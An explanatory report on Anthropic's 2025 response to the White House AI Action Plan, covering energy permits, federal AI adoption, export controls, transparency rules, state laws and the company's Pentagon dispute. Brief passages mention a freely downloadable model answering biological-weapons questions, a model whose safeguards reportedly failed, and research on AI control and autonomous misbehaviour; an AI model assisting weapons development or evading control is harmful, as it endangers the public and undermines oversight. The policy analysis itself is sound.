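# Anthropic's 2025 response to the White House AI Action Plan

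## What was Anthropic responding to, and what had it asked for?

*Thoughts on America's AI Action Plan* (the July post) is a blog post that Anthropic published on 23 July 2025. It responds to "Winning the Race: America's AI Action Plan" (the Action Plan), the White House's strategy for keeping the United States ahead in artificial intelligence, which was released the same day. Anthropic, the San Francisco company behind the Claude AI models, is a frontier developer, meaning a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. It had told the White House in March what such a plan should contain, so it could compare the Action Plan with its own recommendations.

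Anthropic praised most of the Action Plan, in particular the measures on energy, federal use of AI, safety research and government testing of models. It regretted that the plan did little on transparency requirements, which would legally oblige frontier developers to publish how they assess and manage severe risks. It also opposed the administration's recent decision to let Nvidia sell its H20 chip to China again. Nvidia designed the H20 for the Chinese market, with reduced computing power but high memory bandwidth (the amount of data a chip can move between its memory and its processors each second). The decision was not part of the Action Plan, but Anthropic raised it because it thought the H20 sales contradicted the plan's support for export controls, which are government limits on selling or transferring a technology abroad.

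### How the Action Plan came about

President Donald Trump ordered the plan in the first week of his second term, when he signed Executive Order 14179 on 23 January 2025. The Federal Register published it as *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2025). The order made it US policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance" and gave three senior officials 180 days to submit a plan for doing so. It also required them to find and undo any agency actions under President Biden's 2023 AI order that stood in the way of this policy. Trump had revoked Biden's order three days earlier. The plan was deregulatory from the start, and the administration was unsympathetic to proposals for new duties on AI companies.

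The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) then asked the public for ideas in the Federal Register's *Request for Information on the Development of an Artificial Intelligence Action Plan* (2025). The notice of 6 February invited submissions of up to 15 pages by 15 March on any AI policy topic, including chips, energy, procurement and export controls. Respondents had to agree that the government could reuse their text without attribution. NITRD (2025), the federal research-coordination office that collected the comments for OSTP, published 10,068 of them, including Anthropic's ten-page submission of 6 March (the March submission).

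The White House published the Action Plan on 23 July, a day after the 180 days ran out. Anthropic wrote in its July post that many of the plan's recommendations "reflect" its submission. The two do overlap, but that is weak evidence that Anthropic influenced the plan. CSET, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, found that the plan adopted many ideas from prominent respondents, including faster permitting, better security for laboratories and data centers, and federal research into how AI models work internally. Because there were thousands of respondents and the plan doesn't attribute its ideas, nobody outside the drafting team can tell whose version of a shared idea was used.

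### What the plan is, and whom it binds

The plan's three named authors are Michael Kratsios, the director of OSTP; David Sacks, Trump's special advisor for AI and crypto; and Marco Rubio, the secretary of state, who signed as national security adviser. The plan proposes more than 90 federal actions, according to an ABC News report, *Trump administration's new artificial intelligence plan focuses on deregulation, beating China* (Steakin, 2025). The White House's official web page, *America's AI Action Plan*, sorts them under 30 headings in three "pillars".

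The first pillar, on innovation, is the longest. It covers removing regulations, supporting open-weight models (models whose trained parameters anyone may download and modify), retraining workers, researching AI safety problems, and using AI across the government and the military. The second, on infrastructure, covers permits for data centers, the electricity grid, chip factories and cybersecurity. The third, on diplomacy and security, combines selling American AI to allies with keeping advanced chips from rivals. It also assigns testing of frontier models for national security risks to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department body formerly called the US AI Safety Institute.

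The plan does not bind private companies. DLA Piper's *White House unveils US AI Action Plan* (2025), a law firm's briefing, describes it as an executive-branch initiative that introduces no new statutory obligations. Dean Ball, who worked on the plan at the White House, wrote in *America's AI Action Plan*, a post on his newsletter Hyperdimensional, that the drafters looked for steps agencies could take in the next one to three years with existing funding and legal authority. The plan affects companies indirectly, through what the government buys, whom it funds and which permits it speeds up. Trump signed three executive orders the day the plan was released to put parts of it into effect, on data center permitting, AI exports, and what he called "woke AI" in federal agencies.

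The drafters' rule of relying on existing powers partly explains the gap that Anthropic complained about. A general duty on developers to publish safety information would most likely need an act of Congress, though the drafters could still have recommended a bill.

### The six requests of March

Anthropic (2025) divided its March submission into two halves, one on national security and one on prosperity, with three requests in each.

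Anthropic first asked for government testing. It wanted the administration to keep the AI Safety Institute, have the institute and the national security agencies develop tests for dangerous capabilities, and give the testers classified computing facilities and expert staff. As evidence, it cited its newest model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which had shown what the company called concerning improvements in its ability to support aspects of biological weapons development. It also cited DeepSeek R1, a Chinese model that was free to download and had answered most of Anthropic's questions about biological weapons, even when the wording made a malicious purpose obvious. Anthropic did not think R1 itself was dangerous, but it worried about the next such model. The company added that the law should require developers to test if evidence of critical risks emerged, but the government first needed the means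 to gather that evidence.

Anthropic's second request was for tighter export controls. It asked the administration to restrict Nvidia's H20 chip, which the rules did not then cover, and to limit the export of certain model weights, the trained parameters that make up a model. It also proposed requiring countries at high risk of chip smuggling to sign an agreement with Washington before hosting data centers with more than 50,000 American chips. A January 2025 rule let buyers in a middle tier of countries order up to about 1,700 of Nvidia's H100 chips, worth some $40 million, without review, and Anthropic wanted that threshold lowered. It also asked for more money for enforcement.

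Laboratory security came third, with eight recommendations, including classified channels between AI companies and intelligence agencies, faster security clearances for industry staff, and new federal standards for protecting the computing clusters that train and run models. Anthropic tied this request to the previous one, on export controls, because a country that can't buy the chips can still steal the finished model. It warned that one successful theft could seriously harm the export control system.

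The half on prosperity began with energy, and Anthropic proposed a national target of 50 gigawatts of new power for AI by 2027. The fifth request was that the government find every task in which federal employees process text, images, audio or video, and add AI to it. Anthropic wanted the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees agencies' spending and procurement, to clear the obstacles. Anthropic sells AI systems to government agencies and would profit from this, as it would from cheap and plentiful power.

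Anthropic's last and most modest request was for better economic statistics and a study of how AI might affect the tax base. It suggested, for example, adding questions about AI to the Census Bureau's surveys of businesses and of how people spend their time.

None of the six is a transparency requirement, though Anthropic was asking for such requirements by July. The closest mention is in the conclusion, where Anthropic called it "essential" that the administration find ways to encourage companies to share more about how they develop, test and protect their models, and to move toward a common standard of disclosure.

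### The forecast behind the requests

All six requests rest on a premise about timing. Anthropic told OSTP that "powerful AI" could arrive "as soon as late 2026 or 2027", and it defined the term by four properties:

- intellectual ability at or above the level of Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines, including biology, mathematics and engineering;
- command of every interface that a person doing digital work has, from text and video to mouse, keyboard and the internet;
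- the capacity to work through complex tasks alone for hours, days or weeks, asking for clarification when necessary;
- control of physical equipment, such as laboratory instruments and robots, through digital connections.

The company called this "a country of geniuses in a datacenter", a phrase from an October 2024 essay by its chief executive, Dario Amodei.

Anthropic expressed varying confidence about when powerful AI would arrive. In its submission, it stated that powerful AI "will be built during this Administration", which runs to January 2029, but said only that this "could" happen in 2026 or 2027. In the summary on its website, it combined the two into an expectation that such systems "will emerge in late 2026 or early 2027", a much bolder claim and the one that outsiders took up.

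In November 2025, Ryan Greenblatt examined Anthropic's prediction about powerful AI in *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, written for Redwood Research, an AI safety research group. He used Amodei's essay to expand the definition of powerful AI, adding millions of copies working at 10 to 100 times human speed. He concluded that such AI should be able to do AI research with virtually no human help, as well as most white-collar work that people can do remotely. He put the chance of this by early 2027 at about 6%, mainly because of the trend in the length of software tasks that AI can complete. Extending that trend to the end of 2026 gave systems that succeed half the time on tasks of about 16 hours, whereas Anthropic's date seemed to require fully automated research engineering by then. He proposed counting the prediction as failed if AI plainly can't do any of the things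 he described by the start of July 2027.

That date is still ahead, and Anthropic's estimate has shifted a little. In a January 2026 essay reported in Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), Amodei wrote that AI "more capable than everyone" might be only one to two years away. In June, Amodei (2026) wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that powerful AI was likely if the established relation between computing power and ability held for "a year or two longer". That means mid-2027 to mid-2028, which overlaps with the March submission's window but is later than the "early 2027" on the website. ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) reported in November that the company was developing its systems twice as fast as a year before. This counts in Anthropic's favor because Greenblatt's estimate relied on the older trend, though a doubled pace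 is still far from research that needs no people.

A one-year error in the timeline matters less than it might seem when judging the March requests. The energy target is tied to 2027, but testing capacity, secure laboratories and better statistics all take years to build and would also be useful on Greenblatt's timeline. He thought this kind of AI would more likely than not arrive within ten years, and that society was badly underprepared for it.

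### The July post, heading by heading

By July, Anthropic no longer gave a date in its forecast, writing only that powerful systems would arrive "in the coming years". The post opens with a short introduction that gives Anthropic's verdict on the plan. The first section, "Accelerating AI infrastructure and adoption", covers the plan's measures on permits and energy, and four proposals on federal adoption that Anthropic considered close to its own. Under "Democratizing AI's benefits", the company welcomed retraining for displaced workers and the continuation of a pilot program that gives academic researchers access to computing power. The warmest language in the post is in "Promoting secure AI development", where Anthropic called the plan's emphasis on misuse and future risks "appropriate and excellent" and urged the administration to keep investing in CAISI.

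The tone changes in "The need for a national standard". Anthropic asked for public reporting on safety tests, ideally under a single federal rule, and repeated that it opposed blocking state AI laws while Washington fails to act. In the longest section, "Maintaining strong export controls", Anthropic argued that the H20 chip is valuable for inference (running a trained model to produce answers) and that China can't make a substitute with the same memory bandwidth. In the brief "Looking ahead", Anthropic returned to the common ground and offered to cooperate.

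Anthropic's objections stood out because few others objected. Axios' *What we're hearing on the AI action plan* (2025) described the industry's reactions as "glowing". The White House's *Wide Acclaim for President Trump's Visionary AI Action Plan* (2025), published the day after the launch, included Anthropic in a long list of those praising the plan. It quoted the opening praise and friendly ending of Anthropic's post, with an ellipsis replacing everything in between, including the sentence that called strict export controls and transparency standards "crucial next steps". The quoted ending kept a mild reference to "maintaining strong export controls", but a reader of that page would not learn that Anthropic disagreed with the administration about anything.

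### What the post leaves out

In its post, Anthropic didn't comment on several parts of the plan that related to its business or its stated concerns. One was the recommendation that the government buy large language models only from developers who keep them "free from top-down ideological bias". The rule would apply to Anthropic as a vendor, and it raises the question of who decides what counts as bias. The Silicon Valley Leadership Group, a business association that liked much of the plan, told Axios that the accompanying executive order was ambiguously worded.

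Anthropic's response also did not mention the plan's support for open-weight models. That support is in tension with the March submission, because restricting exports of model weights has little effect once anyone in the world can download them. Anthropic had also used a freely available model, DeepSeek R1, as its example of why the government needs to test models.

Anthropic's silence on the plan's biosecurity proposals is harder to explain. According to CSET's summary, the proposals would require institutions with federal research funding to buy synthetic genetic material from suppliers that screen their orders, and the government would enforce the rule. Biological weapons are the danger Anthropic cited most specifically in both documents, yet in July it discussed them only in connection with model testing and its own safeguards.

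In March, Anthropic made eight recommendations on laboratory security. The Action Plan partly addresses them by calling for defense, homeland security and intelligence agencies, together with CAISI, to help AI developers protect their technology against hackers and insiders. In its July post, Anthropic mentioned the subject only as "security coordination", in a list of things it found encouraging, and did not say whether the plan went far enough.

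## Which parts of the plan did Anthropic praise, and did they match its requests?

In July Anthropic praised several measures it had not asked for in March, and did not mention two that were close to its requests. The measures it praised matched its requests most closely on permits and government testing of models.

| Subject | March submission | Action Plan | July post |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power for AI | 50 additional gigawatts by 2027 | No target | No mention of a target |
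| Permits and federal land | Faster reviews; building on federal land | Both, in detail | Praise for faster permits |
| New transmission lines | Faster approvals | Better use of existing lines | No mention |
| AI tools for federal staff | AI in every task involving text, images, audio or video | Access for all staff who could benefit | No mention |
| Testing of frontier models | Keep the AI Safety Institute and expand testing | CAISI leads tests with developers | Praise |
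| Economic statistics | New survey questions about AI | Studies using existing data | No mention |
| Safety research, academic computing, retraining | No request | Measures on all three | Praise |

### Energy

Anthropic's *Build AI in America* (2025), published shortly before the plan, explains why the company cared so much about permits. A very large AI data center requires constructing the building itself, the power plants that supply it, and the transmission lines that connect them. Each needs land-use and environmental permits, potentially from federal, state and local authorities. State and local zoning can take years and is one of the most common reasons energy projects fail. Reviews under the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA), which requires federal agencies to study the environmental effects of projects they approve, can also take years.

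Transmission lines take even longer. They need approval from state utility regulators, and new projects since 2005 have taken more than ten years on average. American companies built 55 miles of high-voltage line in 2023, compared with about 1,700 miles a year in the early 2010s. The local utility then has to connect each new power plant to the grid, which typically takes four to six years. Anthropic wanted to cut that to two or three years. Building the data center alone could take up to two years, so a site meant to open in 2028 needed its permits by 2026, and a delay in any one permit could hold up the whole project.

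Anthropic estimated that the US AI industry would need at least 50 gigawatts of electric capacity by 2028. The largest nuclear plants in the country produce 4 to 4.5 gigawatts. The company expected to use a 5-gigawatt data center for a single training run in 2028. It assumed that "a handful" of American companies would train models at that scale, and four or five such companies would need a total of 20 to 25 gigawatts. Many experts expected inference to need at least as much power as training. If it needed the same amount, the total would be 40 to 50 gigawatts, which puts Anthropic's minimum of 50 at the top of that range.

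Other forecasts also support the total. Anthropic cited one by the research firm SemiAnalysis of 56 gigawatts for AI in the United States by 2028, before counting cooling. The RAND Corporation, a policy research institute, had projected 117 gigawatts worldwide, and the United States accounts for almost half of the power that data centers use. But such forecasts have changed a lot. One from 2023 put worldwide AI demand in 2028 at only 14 to 19 gigawatts. The country would need roughly fifty gigawatts to keep its present share of a fast-growing industry, but Anthropic took for granted that it must keep that share.

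Anthropic's estimate had become less demanding since March. It told OSTP in March that training one frontier model would take about 5 gigawatts by 2027, but in July it expected 2 gigawatts in 2027 and 5 in 2028. In March it wanted 50 additional gigawatts by 2027, while the July figure was for total capacity by 2028. The March target was very ambitious, since the United States added only about 40 gigawatts of generating capacity for all purposes in 2024, while China added more than 400.

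The Action Plan has no target in gigawatts, but many of its permitting measures resemble Anthropic's. According to the archived text in AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), the administration wanted new "categorical exclusions", which exempt whole types of project from detailed NEPA review if they normally do little environmental harm. It also wanted to extend FAST-41, which puts the federal reviews of a large project on a coordinated timetable, to all eligible data centers and their power supplies. It planned to open federal land for data centers and power plants, and to consider a nationwide permit under the Clean Water Act. Anthropic had recommended exclusions, federal land and a nationwide water permit in *Build AI in America*. That report appeared too close to the plan's release to have had much influence on it, so the overlap probably reflects ideas that were already circulating.

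Federal land was important to Anthropic because projects there avoid state and local zoning and instead need a NEPA review, which the federal government can speed up. A categorical exclusion alone doesn't help a developer on private land who is waiting for a county zoning board or a grid connection.

The plan is weaker on the grid. It calls for upgrading existing lines, keeping old power plants open and connecting new ones faster, but it has no specific measure to get new transmission lines built. Anthropic had asked for faster transmission approvals in March. *Build AI in America* had gone further, suggesting that the Department of Energy use its powers to approve some lines in place of state regulators, and that the country set a goal of at least 2,000 miles of new line a year.

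Anthropic's views also differed from the plan on sources of power, but its post did not mention this. The plan gives priority to "dispatchable" sources, which operators can turn on when needed, and names geothermal, nuclear fission and nuclear fusion as technologies to embrace. It does not mention solar power or batteries. Anthropic thought that solar, batteries and geothermal might be the most economical choices for AI training over the next few years, and it warned that restricting developers' options could make the industry less competitive.

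To speed up permits, the plan would loosen rules under the clean air and clean water laws. FedScoop's *Energy agenda for Trump AI plan* described this as the administration "chipping away at environmental protections". Anthropic did not discuss this in July, though its own report had advised choosing sites where construction would do little harm to nearby communities.

#### Would a shortage push developers overseas?

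In the July post, Anthropic repeated its warning that without enough domestic power, American developers "may be forced to relocate operations overseas", where foreign adversaries might gain access to their technology. This is plausible for training clusters, which can go wherever there is enough electricity, whereas inference works best close to customers because distance adds delay. In March, Anthropic had cited two press articles about the growth of data centers in the Middle East and said that some authoritarian governments were already courting American AI companies with cheap energy.

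That shows that other countries want the business, but not that any developer has left for lack of power, so "forced" seems too strong. In March Anthropic had also said that companies might postpone research until more power became available, but it left this out of the July post. Washington can also use export controls to keep American chips out of risky places, as Anthropic had urged, and a data center in a friendly country carries much less of the danger Anthropic described. A power shortage would more likely lead to some delay and some building in allied countries, which is still a reason to fix the permits but a less alarming one.

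#### What the administration did next

According to the American Public Power Association's summary, Trump's accompanying order on data center permits gave agencies ten days to report which NEPA exclusions they could already use, and had the White House's environmental council help them write new ones for data centers. The White House also promised financial support in its fact sheet on the order, *President Donald J. Trump Accelerates Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (2025). This is close to Anthropic's March suggestion of putting existing federal money into energy projects. The order addressed the part of the problem that the president controls, which does not include the state zoning boards and utility regulators that, by Anthropic's account, caused some of the longest delays.

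### Federal use of AI

In its July post, Anthropic listed four of the plan's proposals on federal adoption as "closely aligned" with its own, but only some appear in the plan as Anthropic described them.

The first was that OMB would address "resource constraints, procurement limitations, and programmatic obstacles to federal AI adoption". Anthropic copied this almost exactly from its own wording in March, and the plan does not give OMB that task. The plan does give OMB related tasks. The law firm Akin Gump's summary, *White House Issues Long-Awaited AI Action Plan and Accompanying Executive Orders*, lists tasks such as repealing rules that hinder AI and helping to create a "procurement toolbox" from which agencies could choose AI models. Anthropic had also wanted OMB to work with Congress and to put substantial AI purchases in the president's budget, but neither request appears in the plan.

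Anthropic also praised the plan's public request for information, which would ask businesses and the public which federal regulations hinder AI innovation and adoption in general. Anthropic's March proposal was narrower, asking for an effort to find the rules and procedures that stop federal agencies from using AI themselves.

The third item was "updating federal procurement standards to remove barriers". The plan recommends updating procurement guidelines only to add the condition about ideological bias, which creates a barrier for vendors. The procurement toolbox fits Anthropic's description better. OMB had already rewritten the rules on how agencies use and buy AI in two memoranda. The White House (2025) announced them in April, after the March submission but well before the plan.

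The last item, more use of AI in defense through work with private companies, is a fair if loose description of the plan. The plan calls for the Defense Department to list the tasks it could automate and then automate them as quickly as practicable. It also recommends agreements with cloud companies that would give the military priority access to computing power in a national emergency.

Strangely, Anthropic's response left out the adoption measure that came closest to its own proposal. In March, Anthropic had proposed giving every government worker what it called an AI-powered assistant. The plan would require agencies to ensure, as far as practicable, that all employees whose work could benefit from frontier language models have access to them and training in their use. This would create a very large market for companies like Anthropic.

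### Testing, research and jobs

The administration kept the institute that Anthropic had asked it to preserve, now called CAISI. Under the plan, CAISI would work with developers to evaluate cyber, chemical, biological and nuclear risks. The plan's calls for hiring leading AI researchers into government and for wider use of classified computing also resemble Anthropic's requests. The plan doesn't adopt the company's view that the law should require testing if evidence of critical risks emerged, so the testing depends on developers' cooperation.

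The plan also directed CAISI to examine Chinese models for censorship and agreement with Communist Party talking points. In the July post, Anthropic encouraged the administration to focus CAISI on "the most unique and acute national security risks". Anthropic may have meant that a small testing body should not spend its time on political bias, though it did not say so directly.

Anthropic commended the administration for supporting a kind of research that the company does itself but had not asked for in its March submission. The plan proposed a program led by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, on interpretability (understanding what happens inside a model), control (keeping an AI system within limits) and adversarial robustness (resistance to inputs designed to make a model misbehave). The stated reason was that developers often can't explain why a model gave a particular answer, which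 makes it hard to rely on AI where lives are at stake.

The same is true of the National AI Research Resource, the pilot program that gives academics access to computing power. Anthropic was already a partner. The plan would continue the pilot and prepare a permanent, "lean" operation to follow it.

On jobs, Anthropic welcomed rapid retraining for displaced workers and "pre-apprenticeship AI programs". The Labor Department would use existing funds to pay for retraining people who lose their jobs to AI. The pre-apprenticeships would introduce middle and high school students to the trades that AI infrastructure needs, such as electrical work and the installation of heating and cooling systems. They are closer than the retraining to a recommendation in *Build AI in America*, which called for more support for electricians' apprenticeships because a shortage of skilled workers was slowing construction.

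In March, Anthropic's only requests about the economy were for better data and a study of the tax base. The plan partly met the first request and did not include the second. It told the statistical agencies to study AI's effects on employment using data they already collect, and it proposed a research hub in the Labor Department to produce regular analyses and plan for different levels of disruption. In July, Anthropic mentioned neither measure and wrote about its own economic research instead.

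### Did the requests serve Anthropic's business?

One could object that Anthropic praised the measures that would make it money, since cheap power lowers its costs and federal adoption brings it customers. Other companies liked the same parts of the plan. In statements collected by The American Presidency Project, the chip designer Arm welcomed faster data center construction, the software company Box praised the removal of "roadblocks" to adoption, and the Business Roundtable supported permitting reform. We can therefore learn little about Anthropic from its praise on these subjects, beyond the fact that it is an AI company.

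That is a reason for some skepticism about the company's claims of urgency, especially the claim that developers would be forced abroad. The requests themselves may still be right. The outside power forecasts were broadly as high as Anthropic's, and an agency that spends months processing documents by hand may well benefit from the software.

The objection is weaker for testing. Testing could favor large companies, which can afford it more easily than small competitors. But government evaluators could also find problems that delay a product or embarrass its maker, and Anthropic had been open to making tests compulsory.

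In *Build AI in America*, Anthropic said the government could make developers, rather than ordinary electricity customers, pay for new transmission lines. In 2026, Anthropic pledged to cover grid costs for its own data centers. The pledge makes its energy requests look less self-serving, although it binds only Anthropic and the March submission contained nothing like it.

### The break with the Pentagon

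Anthropic's hopes for federal adoption went badly wrong at the Defense Department. In March 2025 the company urged the department to use "the full extent of their existing authorities" to buy AI faster. It did not name any military uses it would refuse to support, either then or in its July post. Also in July, it signed a $200 million contract with the department.

Anthropic and the Trump administration later fell out over how the military could use Claude. According to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026), Anthropic wanted assurances that the military would not use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance inside the United States. The Pentagon wanted access for all lawful purposes. On 27 February 2026, Trump ordered the federal government to stop using Anthropic's technology. Michigan Public's *President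 Trump bans U.S. government from using Anthropic* (2026) reported that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth then labeled the company a supply chain risk to national security and told military contractors to end all commercial activity with it.

Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two separate legal powers, and the courts ruled differently. In August Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco found that the government had punished the company unlawfully, and she described the supply chain risk designation as "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was 'illegal and baseless'*). Her order also covered the instruction to federal agencies to cut ties with the company, but it left the military free to choose another supplier (Popular AI, 2026, *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude*).

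On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The majority found that the Pentagon had enough grounds to treat Claude's continued presence in its systems as a national security risk. The ruling supports restrictions on the military's use of Claude and on contractors' use of it in Pentagon work. By then the Pentagon had said it no longer used Anthropic's products.

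The administration was not united. Curi (2026), in *Top Pentagon official reaffirms Anthropic blacklist despite Lutnick comments*, reported in September that the Pentagon was standing by the ban after remarks by the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, whose department includes CAISI. But the Pentagon's influence over AI companies has grown since. Emil Michael, its chief technology officer, is a vice chair of the Super Intelligence Force, a White House task force that held its first full meeting in October. Stan (2026), in *Emil Michael says export controls can keep AI labs in line*, reported that Michael's role on the task force covers the government's relationship with the labs and how they report incidents. Anthropic had wanted to work with CAISI, but it now also has to deal with Michael, who is more hostile.

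Michael said Anthropic's return to the Pentagon was not up for discussion. He also claimed the government had once put the company under export controls within two hours, after it refused to withdraw a model whose safeguards had failed.

Anthropic asked the appeals court to reconsider, arguing that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thought in November that the full court would probably rehear the case, because it had reversed rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018.

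## Why did Anthropic want transparency rules, and who should make them?

In the July post, Anthropic argued that frontier developers should have to report publicly on their safety tests and on what their models can do, ideally under "a single national standard". The Action Plan contains no such requirement. CAISI's testing is voluntary, and no company has to publish the results. Anthropic criticized this gently, saying it "would have liked to see the report do more on this topic".

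Anthropic did not ask for transparency rules in its March submission to the White House. It only urged the government to "encourage" companies to share more information. In its October 2024 essay "The case for targeted regulation", which the submission cited in a footnote, Anthropic had already argued for requiring developers to publish their safety policies. It may have left this idea out of the submission because it expected the new administration to reject it. Anthropic published a detailed proposal on 7 July, nearly four months after the deadline for comments and 16 days before the plan came out.

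### What companies would have to publish

Anthropic's *The need for transparency in Frontier AI* (2025) describes rules that Congress, a state or an international body could adopt. They would apply only to the largest developers. Anthropic left the thresholds open but gave examples it had discussed internally: annual revenue of about $100 million, or about $1 billion a year in research or capital spending.

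A covered developer would have to write a "Secure Development Framework" explaining how it assesses and reduces unreasonable risks from its models. The framework would have to cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harm, and harm from models that act on their own in ways their developers did not intend. The developer would publish the framework on its website and certify that it was complying. For each new model, it would publish a system card summarizing the tests, results and safeguards. It could redact details that would endanger the public or the model's security.

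The main enforcement tool is a legal ban on developers making false statements about complying with their own frameworks. An employee who exposed such a statement would be reporting a legal violation, so existing whistleblower protections would apply.

The weakness of this design is that each developer writes the standard it has to meet. A company with a thin framework would comply as long as it described the framework honestly and followed it. Anthropic argued that methods for evaluating models go out of date within months, so rigid government standards would do harm. Disclosure would meanwhile give policymakers the evidence to decide whether they needed stricter rules. That is reasonable for a first step, but until stricter rules are made, public embarrassment is the only pressure on a company to improve a bad framework.

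### Does safety slow innovation?

In the July post, Anthropic argued that responsible development and innovation can coexist, because it, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had all adopted voluntary safety frameworks. These are Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework. Each identifies dangerous capabilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, and sets out what the company will do when a model gets close to having them.

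All three companies kept releasing leading models, so the frameworks clearly didn't hold them back severely. But the companies had chosen terms they found acceptable. OpenAI's April 2025 version, for example, allows the company to relax its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards.

Anthropic's second piece of evidence was its own use of "ASL-3" protections. Its policy defines AI Safety Levels (ASLs), modeled on the biosafety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous germs. ASL-3 is for models that could significantly help people with basic technical training to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Its protections combine stronger security against theft of the model's weights with measures against misuse, mainly automated filters that check conversations as they happen and block dangerous answers. Anthropic activated ASL-3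 when it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. It could no longer rule out that the model needed these protections, though it hadn't established that it did.

Anthropic claimed this step showed that strong protections help it build better and more reliable systems. One release can't show that, because nobody knows how Opus 4 would have done without the safeguards. The safeguards also require more computing. In research published in January 2025, Anthropic found that an early version of the filters added about 24% to the computing needed to run the model. The company could evidently afford this, as its annualized revenue was $7 billion in October, up from $1 billion nine months earlier, according to *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership* (Amodei, 2025).

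The example is also about safeguards, not disclosure. Anthropic could have made a better case for transparency, because summarizing tests that a company has already run costs much less than filtering its users' conversations.

In its proposal of 7 July 2025, Anthropic argued that a law was needed even though the leading companies already published this information, because they could withdraw voluntary disclosures as their models became more powerful. Anthropic itself showed how easily voluntary commitments can change when it rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026. It dropped its pledge to hold back models if it couldn't guarantee adequate safeguards in advance, arguing that stopping alone would achieve little while competitors continued. The new version also added regular public risk reports. The proposed law would not have prevented Anthropic from dropping the pledge, since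 it would have let developers weaken their frameworks as long as they described them truthfully.

### The ten-year moratorium

Anthropic wrote in the July post that it shared the administration's concern about a "patchwork" of state laws. But it opposed preemption, in which federal law overrides state law, if the federal government had no rule of its own.

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year moratorium on most state AI laws as part of the One Big Beautiful Bill, Trump's tax and spending package. Amodei attacked the moratorium in a newspaper article in June. According to CryptoSlate's *Anthropic CEO calls for AI transparency*, he suggested that states pass narrow disclosure rules that would apply until Congress enacted a national standard. The Senate voted 99 to 1 on 1 July to remove the moratorium from the bill.

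The Action Plan then took a softer approach. It says that federal AI money should not go to states "with burdensome AI regulations that waste these funds", but that Washington should not interfere with "prudent laws" either. The Office of Management and Budget was to work with agencies to consider a state's "AI regulatory climate" when awarding discretionary funds. The Federal Communications Commission was to examine whether state AI rules interfered with its work. Since the plan defines neither "burdensome" nor "prudent", a state legislator could not tell whether a transparency law would cost the state money. Anthropic didn't mention these passages in its post, although a threat to funding could discourage states from regulating almost as effectively as a ban.

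### Sacks's accusation

On 14 October 2025 David Sacks, one of the plan's three named authors, accused Anthropic on X of "regulatory capture", meaning bending regulation to its own advantage. He said its strategy relied on "fear-mongering" and that the company was responsible for a frenzy of state regulation that was hurting startups. He was responding to an essay by Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark about the dangers of AI.

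Amodei replied a week later without naming Sacks. He listed the company's work for the government, including its defense contract, and noted that Anthropic had "publicly praised President Trump's AI Action Plan". He said Anthropic had opposed only "a single proposed amendment" in the tax bill, the moratorium, and that nearly every senator had also voted against it. He responded that startups were among Anthropic's most important customers. He added that California's new AI law, which Anthropic had supported, exempted companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue, and that Anthropic had proposed an early version of this exemption.

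The praise for the plan is a weak answer to the charge, because a company can like most of a government's program and still lobby for rules that favor itself. The exemption is a better answer, though it is a little narrower than Amodei made it sound. Under the statute, any developer that trains a model with more than 10^26 computing operations must publish a basic report on it and report serious incidents, whatever the developer's revenue. But few startups can afford to train a model that large. The $100 million threshold that Anthropic gave as an example in July would have covered more companies than California's does.

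The remaining charge is that Anthropic promoted rules it already followed, which would require little change from it and might embarrass competitors who published less. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a think tank report on state and international AI rules, found that state legislatures tended to pass modest bills of this sort, which mirrored industry practice, while the most demanding bills failed. That pattern suggests companies had influence, but it is hard to reconcile with a regulatory frenzy. A law that benefits Anthropic can also be good policy.

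### The state laws

Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's law, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), in September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. Large developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, meaning the risk that a single incident causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. If they materially change the framework, they have 30 days to publish the new version and their reasons. They must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, and the attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation. The act also protects whistleblowers.

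The bill resembles Anthropic's July proposal but adds incident reports and fines. Anthropic endorsed the bill before it passed. It later said that developers like itself should be transparent about severe risks, and that the law left them free to decide how to carry out their safety measures.

New York followed with the RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), it takes effect on 1 January 2027 and requires developers with more than $500 million in revenue to report a critical incident within 72 hours. Anthropic welcomed the law and urged Congress to build on the two states' work.

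Illinois went further in July 2026 with SB 315, which also takes effect at the start of 2027. The law firm Morrison Foerster described it in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, beginning in 2028. The audits address the main gap in Anthropic's original proposal by requiring someone other than the developer to check its work.

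### The administration's campaign against state laws

Trump moved against state AI laws again on 11 December 2025 with Executive Order 14365, "Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence". The order created a Justice Department task force to challenge those laws in court. It also made some federal broadband money depend on a state's AI rules, as the Action Plan had foreshadowed. The Commerce Department had until 11 March 2026 to identify the state laws it considered too onerous. States were still waiting for clarity after that deadline passed, according to Faegre Drinker's *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence and Other Developments*.

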